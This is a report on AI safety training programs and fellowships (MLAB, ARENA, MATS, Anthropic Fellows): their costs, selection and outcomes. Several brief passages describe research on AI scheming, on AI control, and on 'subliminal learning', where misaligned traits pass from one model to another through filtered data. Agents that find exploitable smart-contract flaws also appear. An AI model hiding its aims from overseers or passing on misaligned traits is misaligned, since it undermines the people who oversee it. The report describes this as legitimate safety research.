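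Redwood planned the next run for 15 August to 2 September 2022, with about 40 places. Applicants had to be strong programmers and comfortable with about a year of university mathematics, including eigenvalues and basic vector calculus. They took online tests and then spoke to one of the organisers. Redwood expected about half of them to be students. It advertised for paid teaching assistants, who had to know the material already or spend a month learning it beforehand. Redwood had spent months on interpretability research and planned to add more of it to the course.

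Redwood also used MLAB to recruit, much as MIRI had used the AIRCS workshops. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the January run, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. Only nine or ten participants could start a job immediately, because about two-thirds were students who could not. MLAB produced hires at a much higher rate than AIRCS. But Redwood had many more applicants than places and chose people who could already program well, so it might have hired some of them without a bootcamp. It did not publish the cost per participant.

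### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23 Redwood ran the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Mechanistic interpretability looks for the exact steps behind a particular model behaviour. Redwood planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley, most of them in December and January, for one week of MLAB-style training and the rest of the month on research directed by its staff. Participants had to know PyTorch already but did not need a research plan.

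Redwood Research wanted research results, possible recruits, and practice in running a large joint project, in case alignment someday required one. Interpretability work had been hard to divide among many people because there was no agreed way to check a beginner's explanation of a model. Redwood thought causal scrubbing, a method that turns an explanation into a set of tests, provided one.

Suppose a model can tell whether the brackets in a line of text are balanced, and a researcher thinks it does this by counting opening and closing brackets. If that is correct, replacing the model's internal activity on one line with its activity on another line that has the same counts should leave its accuracy about the same. If its accuracy drops sharply, the explanation has left something out. The method can't prove an explanation correct, but it can reject wrong ones, which saves a supervisor much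 of the work of checking each explanation by hand.

Redwood's earlier research had shown why the checking mattered. Its researchers had identified the part of a small GPT-2 model that seemed mainly responsible for working out who receives something in a sentence. When they removed that part's influence, the model did the task almost as well as before because other parts changed their behaviour to compensate, though the researchers did not know why this happened.

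Shlegeris thought REMIX would probably produce enough research to justify running it, but admitted that training people and gaining experience were also reasons to run it. His main concern was that Redwood had chosen behaviours that were easy to explain. When its researchers looked at how a model chose between "is" and "was", they found many small effects instead of one simple procedure, and he suspected that most of what language models do is like this. If he was right, REMIX participants learned to do careful experiments on atypical cases.

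Like MLAB, REMIX was hard to combine with a job. One software engineer who read the announcement wrote that no employer he worked for would give him two months off to attend. Others replied that they had seen companies allow sabbaticals and that he should ask.

### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Scholars course reached people whom MLAB would not have admitted. It was mainly for undergraduates, and half of those who finished were in their first or second year. Students worked from home for 30 to 40 hours a week over ten weeks, one week longer than planned. The total of 300 to 400 hours was more than twice that of MLAB, and students had to keep themselves working.

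The course spent two weeks on general machine learning, three on deep learning and three on safety research, and ended with an optional project. Students watched online lectures, wrote programs and read papers, and had to summarise each paper and name a real strength and a real weakness. They could ask for help during 16 hours of online office hours a week, spread across time zones. The materials were public, so anyone could have studied them alone, but the Center gave participants structure, help and a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project.

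More than 450 people applied and the Center admitted just over 100. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, published a long account of what went wrong. Students had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later told him they had thought this was an exaggeration. Some did not know enough programming. The deep-learning weeks were too fast, which left students about two weeks for safety research instead of three. Because many students had already seen basic machine learning, he recommended dropping that part to make room.

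Woodside also blamed the deadlines. Assignments were due a week after the material they covered, so students who procrastinated did not start the material until the next week had begun. At first he was reluctant to grant extensions except for reasons such as illness, and he suspected that some students left because they did not think they could get one. He had too few assistants to lead every weekly discussion group, and some students ended up in a video call where nobody had a camera on.

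Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, about one in five of those admitted. At least two appeared to have joined for the money and never intended to do any of the work themselves. But students who struggled with the assignments were more likely to copy, and one did not seem to know the rules for programming assignments, because Woodside had not written a detailed policy. He thought the stipend had probably made cheating more common, but he still defended it because most graduates told him they could not have taken part without it.

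Woodside estimated that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. The usual 95 percent interval would be roughly 1.7 to 18, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, although it is unlikely to be due to chance. Women more often gave personal, family or health reasons for dropping out. Woodside thought he should have contacted students who were falling behind much earlier and offered extensions without waiting for them to ask.

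Forty-four of the 63 graduates said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one said the opposite. Every graduate answered the survey because the Center required it before paying the last part of the stipend, but no dropouts answered it. Woodside thought he should have included more arguments against the case for AI risk. Ninety percent of the graduates had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course, so the Center was mostly teaching people who were already interested.

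The Center did not repeat the course, which had depended on money from the FTX Future Fund, and Redwood did not hold a third MLAB.

### From MLAB to ARENA

Several people who read about MLAB in 2022 asked Redwood for its exercises to study alone, and one of them was considering running a version in Finland. Redwood kept the material private. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp that McDougall founded in London, made its material public, and most later bootcamps have been able to copy it.

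O'Rourke and McDougall combined MLAB's curriculum with one by the researcher Jacob Hilton and with what they had learned from ARENA's first run. They kept MLAB's pair programming and emphasis on exercises. ARENA's second run lasted from 22 May to 30 June 2023, twice as long as MLAB, and added reinforcement learning and a project to the work on transformers.

| | MLAB, January 2022 | ARENA, May–June 2023 | ARENA, October–November 2026 |
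|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 weeks, optional fourth | 6 weeks | 5 weeks, first optional |
| Subjects | PyTorch, building and training transformers | fundamentals, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, training at scale | fundamentals, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, testing models |
| Project | optional | yes | 1 week |
| Participants | 28 | at least 16 | about 30 places |
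| Exercises | private | public | public |

Participants in 2023 liked the transformer and interpretability exercises best. They gave lower ratings to the last two parts of the course, reinforcement learning and training at scale (running one training job on many processors at once). In both, participants had used ready-made software that hid the details they wanted to understand. The organisers dropped training at scale as a separate subject and moved its most important material into other weeks. The organisers also thought they had spent too much time on interpretability. They believed newcomers chose it partly because programs such as ARENA had produced so much good teaching material about it.

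ARENA added a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, in its autumn 2024 run. Participants write multiple-choice tests, build AI agents and test the agents with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. By 2026 the course also covered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be trying to cause harm.

In one reinforcement learning exercise, for example, participants build a program that learns the value of each action by trial and error. After every action, the program moves its estimate of that action's value toward r + γV, where r is the immediate reward, V is the estimated value of the best next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and V is 5, the target is 5.5. ARENA reported that during its eighth run, in May and June 2026, participants' average confidence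 that they could build such a program rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

Because the material is free, the method has spread well beyond London. By late 2023 more than 2,800 people had visited the site with the exercises, and ML4Good, another bootcamp program, had asked to use parts of them. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish bootcamp in which 12 people studied ARENA's curriculum online for five weeks and then met in person for a final week. Its organisers found that they had planned too little and spent much of the time reacting to problems. Releasing the exercises carries a risk that MLAB avoided by keeping its material secret, since they can help people who want to make AI more powerful as easily as people who want to make it safe. O'Rourke and McDougall held back some new subjects partly for this reason. Soon after the 2023 run, recruiters from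 OpenAI and Anthropic asked them which participants they recommended. ARENA tries to manage the risk by admitting people who seem likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general.

### What ARENA costs

O'Rourke and McDougall considered ARENA's 2023 run "quite expensive" and expected to save money by moving to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety organisations. ARENA pays for participants' travel, visas, housing and food but gives them no stipend.

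A reader commenting on ARENA's report on its autumn 2024 run objected that nobody could judge the program's value without knowing its budget, and doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for participants to find out that AI safety didn't suit them. An organiser replied, without giving a figure, that ARENA was among the most cost-effective technical programs because it chose people carefully and paid no stipends.

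Grants allow a rough estimate of the cost per participant. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records £245,895, about $318,000, which another reader took to be the budget for the autumn 2024 run. With 33 participants, that is about $9,600 each. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a later grant of £817,200, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* shows that it grew to £845,790, about $1,037,000. If it paid for the next three runs, which had 84 participants, the cost was about $12,300 each. For 2023, Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* lists $223,569 to Conjecture, a London company, to host the program, and mentions another grant without giving its size. Without the other grant, that is at most $14,000 for each of the 16 people who answered the survey. The move to LISA therefore probably saved money at first,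 though some of the saving seems to have disappeared since. These grants may also have paid for new exercises and for staff between runs, which would make the cost per person look higher than it was.

ARENA's value for money is less clear. For its eighth run, it received 571 applications and admitted 27 people, of whom 26 finished. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. For the evaluations week, they estimated that learning the material alone would have taken only 1.3 weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was having a structure that made the learning happen at all, rather than speed. Woodside's students said something similar about ML Safety Scholars.

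By the end of ARENA's eighth run, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had accepted them before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them because of contacts made during the program. ARENA called the results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", which was too strong a claim to make so soon. Four of the 33 people in the autumn 2024 group had new jobs, and ARENA's report did not establish how many would have found them without the program.

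The participants had also changed. In 2024, ten of the 33 participants had more than four years' experience as software engineers, and four had or were pursuing a PhD. In the eighth run, four of the 26 had more than a year of professional software experience, and 12 had or were pursuing a PhD. Eight of the 26 were already working in AI safety or had recently been in another program. ARENA had started as a way for engineers to enter the field, but it was increasingly teaching people already in or near the field to run experiments.

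ARENA's ninth run began in London on 5 October 2026. ARENA says some of its alumni work at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and others went on to mentored fellowships such as MATS.

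## MATS, from a six-week trial to three cohorts a year

People who finished AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 had spent seven weeks reading and discussing the main arguments, but had few ways to move on to research. That autumn the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, started a program for them called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS.

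### The trial

SERI asked the course's facilitators in Cambridge to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people they recommended. Those it chose were paid to work ten hours a week for six weeks through a reading list by Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI and did all the mentoring. For the final task, each participant rewrote an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post, to explain it more clearly and extend it.

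SERI planned to publish the 10 to 15 resulting posts in December 2021. It asked readers for their opinions, but Hubinger decided who would continue. Those who continued would spend two months, alone or in a team, on a problem from his list of open questions, and SERI hoped to give them longer if he thought the research was good. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the program in three grants to BERI, which helped SERI with the finances.

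The organisers used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles, as Hubinger and his co-authors had done in "Risks from Learned Optimization", rather than running experiments. The programme's name no longer includes the word. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and theory is one of seven research areas open to applicants.

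### Open applications and more mentors

In spring 2022 SERI invited anyone to apply. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) names six mentors, including Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Applicants had to answer selection questions written by each mentor they wanted to work with. The organisers planned four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week research sprint with a mentor, both online, followed by eight weeks in Berkeley for those who did well. MATS's current figures for that summer differ slightly, with seven mentors, 31 fellows and five weeks online.

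The organisers thought that mentors' time was the scarcest resource, and designed the program around it. They would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and mentors could leave whenever they liked. For the first few months they preferred newcomers to work on a mentor's agenda, partly so that they could be useful as research assistants. The organisers supported several agendas at once in case one failed. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of alignment research because they lacked contacts in the field, colleagues to talk to or savings, or because they disliked risk.

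One reader pointed out that the program's stages would put off risk-averse people. An undergraduate might turn down another summer job and then lose the place in mid-July, after two weeks with a single mentor. The reader suggested shorter sprints with two or three mentors, or paid work summarising research for anyone not matched with a mentor. The risk would matter little if nearly everyone passed the sprint, but the organisers did not say how many they expected to pass.

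By 2026 most fellows went straight into full-time research. The main exception was the stream led by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. For summer 2026 he planned to admit about 32 people to five weeks of online training and then choose about eight for the twelve weeks in person. Participants take a much greater risk than the one the reader had complained about, but the online phase ends in March, which leaves them time to find something else for the summer.

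Applicants to the third cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, could choose among 17 mentors, including Nanda, Richard Ngo, Alex Turner and Nate Soares. They could also propose their own research without a mentor, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

The costs rose quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort. For the third, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI and gave $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit. The total for the third cohort was about $3.6 million, 18 times the cost of the original two-month program.

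### London, longer extensions and independence

An extension is a further funded period for selected participants after the main program. In summer 2022 the organisers offered only to continue funding promising people at their mentors' discretion. That October, Open Philanthropy set aside $457,380 for scholars who had started in Berkeley to do an extension in London, where Conjecture provided the office and operations staff (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). Together with the grants for the second cohort, this comes to about $47,000 for each of the 31 fellows, several times the cost of a place on ARENA, although MATS lasted longer and paid stipends.

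London suited people who could not stay long in the United States, because non-citizens could generally visit the US for only about three months at a time but could get permission to do independent research in Britain for six. MATS co-founders Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith also co-founded LISA, the London office that ARENA later moved into. The extension was optional at first but grew into the longer part of the program.

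| Cohort | Full-time research phase | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 8 weeks | at the mentor's discretion |
| Winter 2022–23 | 8 weeks | 2 months |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| Summer 2025 | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 6 to 12 months |

In 2023 MATS explained that two months were sometimes too short to identify promising researchers. Scholars in the 2024 extension generally said they wanted to stay because their research was only gaining momentum when the main program ended and their results were far from publishable. MATS reported that about three-quarters of these scholars eventually published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers.

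MATS separated from Stanford in the same period. In the winter of 2022–23 it was still a joint project of SERI and BERI, and until 2024 BERI was its legal sponsor and received donations on its behalf. MATS's *Financial Transparency* describes the organisation since then as an independent public charity that controls a British company as its sole member. Kidd, a physicist who had done alignment research for SERI, is chief executive, and Smith is chief operating officer. Participants can write directly to the board through a form whose responses staff cannot read.

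MATS still depended on its main funder after becoming independent of the university. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided roughly $20 million, or 96 percent, of the approximately $20.9 million it received in cash. Their share had been about two-thirds in 2024, when BERI also transferred $1.5 million. These gifts may cover more than a year's work, so they do not measure annual spending. AI companies whose staff act as mentors have given small amounts of computing credits or product access, with estimated values of $35,000 from Anthropic, $100,000 from Google and $120,000 from OpenAI.

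In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort to its usual winter and summer ones to train more people. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September in Berkeley and London and introduced two areas, biosecurity and a track for people who want to start organisations or help the field grow.

### A fellow's path through the autumn 2026 program

Applicants for autumn 2026 had until 7 June to fill in a general form, which took an hour or two. On it they chose one or more tracks, or broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who advanced then completed assessments that depended on the track, including coding tests, writing samples and work tests. MATS also sent their referees a questionnaire instead of asking for reference letters.

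Candidates then applied to as many individual streams as they liked and ranked them. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors interviewed and ranked the candidates, and MATS combined the two sets of rankings so that each successful applicant received only one offer, in late July or early August.

The most detailed description of how MATS scores applicants is an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, apparently by MATS itself. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 then applied to streams, which made about 120 offers. On the empirical track, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent.

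MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was only adjacent to the chosen streams, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 for research, 71 for technical skills and 80 for soft skills would total 40 + 24.85 + 12 = 76.85 with directly relevant experience, but 60.85 with distant experience. Mathematical ability was only a fifth of the technical score, or 7 percent of the total, so a perfect mark in mathematics could not close the gap. MATS advertises for people whom traditional selection might overlook, but this formula would have made it hard for many of them to reach a mentor on that track. Applicants may not use language models to write their answers unless a test allows it.

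This autumn's Anthropic stream began with a session in which the company's researchers pitched projects. Fellows could also pitch their own. They then had about a week to try out ideas and submit their preferences, and from the second week they worked on an assigned project. Whoever proposed the project usually becomes the main mentor, meets the team weekly and makes the important decisions. Some teams also meet every day without a mentor.

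Other streams work differently. Fellows with the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, work in its offices and spend about a quarter of their time with researchers other than their mentor. In a stream on scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers, the mentors set the general direction. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose a project and meets them for half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays, but has told them not to expect help debugging code.

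MATS requires mentors to give at least an hour a week, and its own research managers provide some of the support that mentors don't. It holds seminars and workshops two or three times a week. About halfway through, each fellow writes a research plan describing the danger the project addresses, how the results could reduce it and what the fellow will produce. Fellows present their work at a symposium at the end of the program, in early December this year.

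Fellows can then apply for an extension, which begins about two weeks later and is based mainly in London. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80 percent succeeded in recent cohorts. Extensions last six months by default, and fellows can apply for another six. After a ten-week program, a six-month extension makes up more than two-thirds of a fellow's time at MATS.

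### An example of the research

One example of a fellow's work is *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, the former CHAI intern Lawrence Chan, and Nanda, which MATS lists among its alumni's research. The paper examines whether different neural networks learn the same internal method when they train on similar tasks. If they do, an explanation of one model might carry over to others.

The tasks came from group theory, the mathematics of operations that combine two things into a third of the same kind. One example is adding hours on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A network can solve this by treating each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. For a = 9 and b = 5, the answer 2 gives cos 360°, or 1, while the answer 3 gives cos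 330°, or about 0.87.

Chughtai and his co-authors found a version of this method that works for any finite group, with matrices in place of rotations. They took apart small trained networks, found that the networks used this method, and then checked the explanation by disabling parts of them. The evidence for universality was mixed because the networks all used methods from the same family, but which ones a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The experiment needs only small models, so it is a manageable project for someone with a few months and one supervisor.

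### What happened to alumni

In 2024 MATS published a survey of people from its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (46 percent), 78 percent were working on alignment, including the 29 percent of respondents who were doing alignment research without an employer. Only one person (1.4 percent) worked on AI capabilities, meaning research to make AI more powerful.

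More than half of the alumni, about 85 people, did not answer. Someone who has left the field, or has taken a job that other alumni would disapprove of, has less reason to reply than someone whose career is going well. The 78 percent of respondents working on alignment were about 56 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. If none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, the true share was 36 percent, and if half of them were, it was about 63 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range. The finding on capabilities is weaker still, because a handful of capabilities researchers among the 85 would multiply it several times.

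The independent researchers are also hard to interpret. Some were probably finishing good projects on a grant, while others may have been looking for a job. A smaller MATS study suggests that both happened. MATS contacted the 36 people in the 2024 extension five months after they finished, and 18 replied. Of those, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join an established safety organisation or company, and MATS could not identify anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded.

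MATS has since made a stronger claim. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a 2025 announcement, reported that 80 percent of pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. As worded, the claim covers all alumni, not just survey respondents, but the announcement gives no method. The figure also includes security work, which the 2024 categories did not mention. For 80 percent of the first four programs to be in the field, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents would have to be there too, roughly the same proportion as among respondents. This is possible, because there were many more jobs by 2025 and some independent researchers will have found one. MATS could settle the matter by publishing how many alumni it traced and how it classified them.

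A year later, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026) gave a lower figure of 75 percent for everyone who finished before 2026. The later groups had had less time to find work, which may explain the drop, but a change in how MATS counts could also explain it.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. According to the unsigned analysis, people with successful careers were more likely to answer, so the results are an upper limit on the program's effect. The analysis also contains contradictions that make it unreliable. For example, alumni are said to have credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but the analysis counts 32 mentions of skills, 30 of the CV and 24 of connections. The CV and a mentor's reference, which had 21 mentions, still seem to matter a great deal, as they did to many participants in AI Safety Camp.

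None of these surveys shows what alumni would have done without MATS, but *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports the participants' own guesses. Of the 63 scholars that winter, who could choose several answers, 24 percent said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. So the program probably brought some people into the field and gave others who were already in it a supervisor and colleagues.

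Kidd has argued that MATS participants should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city with other safety researchers and hope to find a mentor there. He added that many applicants MATS rejected were very capable and had no better option. MATS has the mentors' rankings, so it could check this by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed an offer.

### Organisations founded by alumni

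About 10 percent of alumni have co-founded an active AI safety start-up, by MATS's count, and alumni have started more than 30 organisations or other initiatives. The best known is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was in Hubinger's stream in the winter of 2022–23. On a page of testimonials chosen by MATS, he writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. Founders need to know and trust one another, and he thought MATS had let them watch each other work without any commitment.

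Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort and stream, became executive director of Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Thomas Larsen, who took part in two cohorts, worked at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for safety legislation. Another alumnus, who had no academic background, worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system for automatically provoking bad behaviour in models. MATS alumni also helped found organisations including Leap Labs, Atla AI, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs.

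The people who ran MATS sometimes helped these organisations directly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists Kidd and Hubinger among four people who approved the first funding for Timaeus, $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and the merger led to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. The early money was probably important, so Timaeus's success cannot be credited to the research fellowship alone. Manifund was also raising money when it chose this example, so it had good reason to pick its best one.

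### The objection to recruiting so many people

As programs like MATS grew, critics argued that the programs were expanding the field too quickly. Around the time of its summer 2023 cohort, MATS agreed that the concerns were real and replied to three of them in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*.

One concern was that there would not be enough jobs or funding for all the new researchers. MATS pointed to alumni who had started teams and were hiring others, and expected more funders and employers to appear as interest in AI grew. It also counted someone who went back to a university or an ordinary company as a success if they did more alignment research there or learned skills that would help them return later. The first part of this answer has held up well, because many more organisations now hire safety researchers. But in 2023 it was a prediction, and the people looking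 for work after the 2024 extension had to cope with the delay. The last part makes the program very hard to judge, since almost any career can count as a success.

Critics also feared that MATS would bring people into machine learning who would end up making AI more powerful. MATS replied that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical scholar was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10 percent were undergraduates. It advertised mainly where people interested in AI safety would see it. It also kept stipends well below industry internship pay and required scholars to know AI safety to the level of AGI Safety Fundamentals, partly to discourage people with other motives.

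MATS then estimated that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, many of whom, it thought, did pointless work such as generating images. On this estimate, one scholar per cohort who went into safety would make up for five who went into capabilities. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the ratio, for which MATS gave little evidence. The ratio also assumes typical capabilities researchers, whereas MATS selects unusually able people, and its alumni often join the companies that build the most advanced models. A critic who thinks that one such person could speed up a leading company would therefore reject the ratio.

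MATS has also lowered some barriers to entry since 2023. In 2026 it told applicants that they needed no previous experience in AI safety, and it welcomed researchers who had never worked in machine learning. As a result, MATS can no longer rely on background knowledge to screen for motivation.

The remaining concern was that newcomers would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", which meant learning how a mentor saw the problem without assuming that the mentor was right. It housed people from different streams together, invited speakers who disagreed with one another and required scholars to justify their project in a written plan. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged. Fellows today still write the plan, but in some streams the mentor chooses the direction before they arrive. Inexperienced researchers probably get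 more done this way, as CHAI's interns did, but some fellows end up defending their mentor's choice when they explain how their project will reduce the risks of AI.

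## Fellowships run by AI companies and at Constellation

A company that runs its own fellowship controls admissions, the length of the program and research management, although a partner may handle applications and support the fellows. Its staff choose the research questions, and the company pays for computing and can watch the fellows work for months before deciding whom to hire. An Anthropic researcher who mentors a MATS stream can also recommend a fellow to colleagues, but MATS runs the admissions, sets the length of the program and supplies the research managers. Fellows in a company's own program get a supervisor who knows where its researchers are stuck, but they spend the program on work that suits a company they may hope to join.

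### Earlier company programs

Companies were training newcomers to AI before any of them ran a fellowship for safety research. When OpenAI announced its residency, it said it had hired more than 20 people full-time from its earlier Scholars and Fellows programs in three years, and that they made up one in six of its technical staff. The six-month residency began in April 2022. It replaced most of the earlier programs' coursework with work on active projects alongside OpenAI's teams, and residents received full salaries. One track was for software engineers, and the other was for researchers from fields such as mathematics, physics and neuroscience.

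These programs taught AI in general. Two of the former participants OpenAI quoted worked on commercial applications and on models that handle more than text, not on safety. Anthropic's first residency was similarly broad. *Resident*, a job listing from about 2024, offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of mentored machine-learning research. Anthropic wanted applicants who were interested in making AI safe, but also curious about large models and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. Some residents probably went into safety work, since the topics included interpretability and human feedback, but neither company said how many.

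### The Anthropic Fellows Program

In December 2024 Anthropic announced a fellowship for AI safety research. The company's researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, including one on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Anthropic concluded that it could make faster progress by supporting talented people in their first safety research, whatever their experience. It planned a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows, mainly mid-career technical professionals, would work full-time for six months from March 2025 without becoming Anthropic employees. It wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

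Later cohorts have lasted four months, with extensions possible, which is still longer than the 10 to 12 weeks of recent main programs at MATS. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, handles admissions for the safety fellows. Applicants for the May and July 2026 cohorts went through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They needed fluent Python but no PhD, publications or machine learning experience. cleverhack repeats a secondhand estimate that fewer than 2 percent of applicants get in. Unlike MATS, Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

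Anthropic's researchers then pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor who proposed it. Fellows work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley or London, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to $60,000 per fellow over four months, which is nearly as much as the stipend and more than AI Safety Camp raised for an entire edition of 25 projects. Most fellows use open-source models and public APIs, which let a program send requests to a company's model and receive its answers.

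### Two of the fellows' projects

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their co-authors studied what one AI model learns from text written by another. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a separate research group. The team had a "teacher" model that loved owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even when the team strictly filtered the numbers. The effect, which Anthropic calls "subliminal learning", occurred only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model.

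A simplified calculation helps explain why the starting weights matter. Let h be the direction in which a model's weights must move to make it like owls more, and g the direction that raises some unrelated output, such as the next number it writes. If training moves the teacher a small distance ε along h, its numbers shift by about ε(g·h), where g·h measures how much the two directions overlap. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy this shift by moving along g in proportion to the shift. Its liking for owls therefore changes in proportion to ε(g·h)², which is never negative. For example, overlaps of 0.3 and −0.3 both give 0.09ε. A student with different starting weights has a different overlap, so the same numbers may push it towards owls or away from them.

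A company that trains a model on another model's output could therefore pass on a bad trait even after removing every suspicious-looking example. The calculation covers only one small step, so the evidence for this in real language models comes from the experiments.

Fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, built AI agents that looked for flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. A flaw in one may let a stranger take the money. The agents identified $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities and discovered two flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic concluded that AI systems could now attack software profitably without human help. The $4.6 million reflects how much money the contracts held as well as how skilled the agents were. The two new flaws are better evidence of skill, because the agents could not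 have read about them in their training data.

Anthropic also uses some of the research in its products. It credits a fellow with a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. It describes the method as a key part of its protections for models at the third level of its safety scheme.

### Papers and jobs

Anthropic has described the program's results differently over time.

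| Applications for | Research | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May and July 2026 | over 80% produced papers "in our previous cohorts" | over 40% received an offer |
| September 2026 | over 80% produced papers "in one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received an offer |
| January 2027 | over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work | over 35% joined |

The drop from 80 to 65 percent does not necessarily mean the fellows became less productive. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the higher figure to the first cohort. If that cohort had 15 fellows, each accounted for nearly 7 percentage points. The later figure covers all participants since 2025, including recent fellows who had had little time to publish. However, "published work" may include software and blog posts, in which case fewer than 65 percent have published papers. Anthropic's earlier posting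 also implied that 80 percent was typical of several cohorts, whereas the next one limited the figure to a single cohort.

The job figures also measure different things. Some fellows turn down their offers, so the share who join will usually be smaller than the share with offers. Thirty-five percent of all 200 fellows would be about 70 new employees, though the true number is probably a little lower because some fellows were still in the program. For comparison, MIRI's whole research team had six people in 2015. Anthropic chose the fellows from a large pool and might have hired some of them without the program, but the program has clearly become an important source of staff for the company's safety teams.

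Anthropic reports having helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere but gives no number. The number would be useful because a fellowship that mainly supplies staff to one company affects the field differently from one that also supplies universities, governments and independent testers.

### Fellows who do not work on safety

For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered two programs, one in AI safety and one in AI security, whose fellows were to help defenders use AI to protect code and infrastructure. In May 2026 Business Today, an Indian magazine, reported that Anthropic was expanding the two programs to five tracks: safety, security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and performance, and economics and policy.

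Anthropic changed its description of the program at the same time. In the earlier posting, it described the program as "designed to accelerate AI safety research" and looked for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the posting for the reinforcement learning track, it described the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent" and looked for people who wanted to make sure that AI is safe and good for society, a motivation that almost anyone who works in AI could claim.

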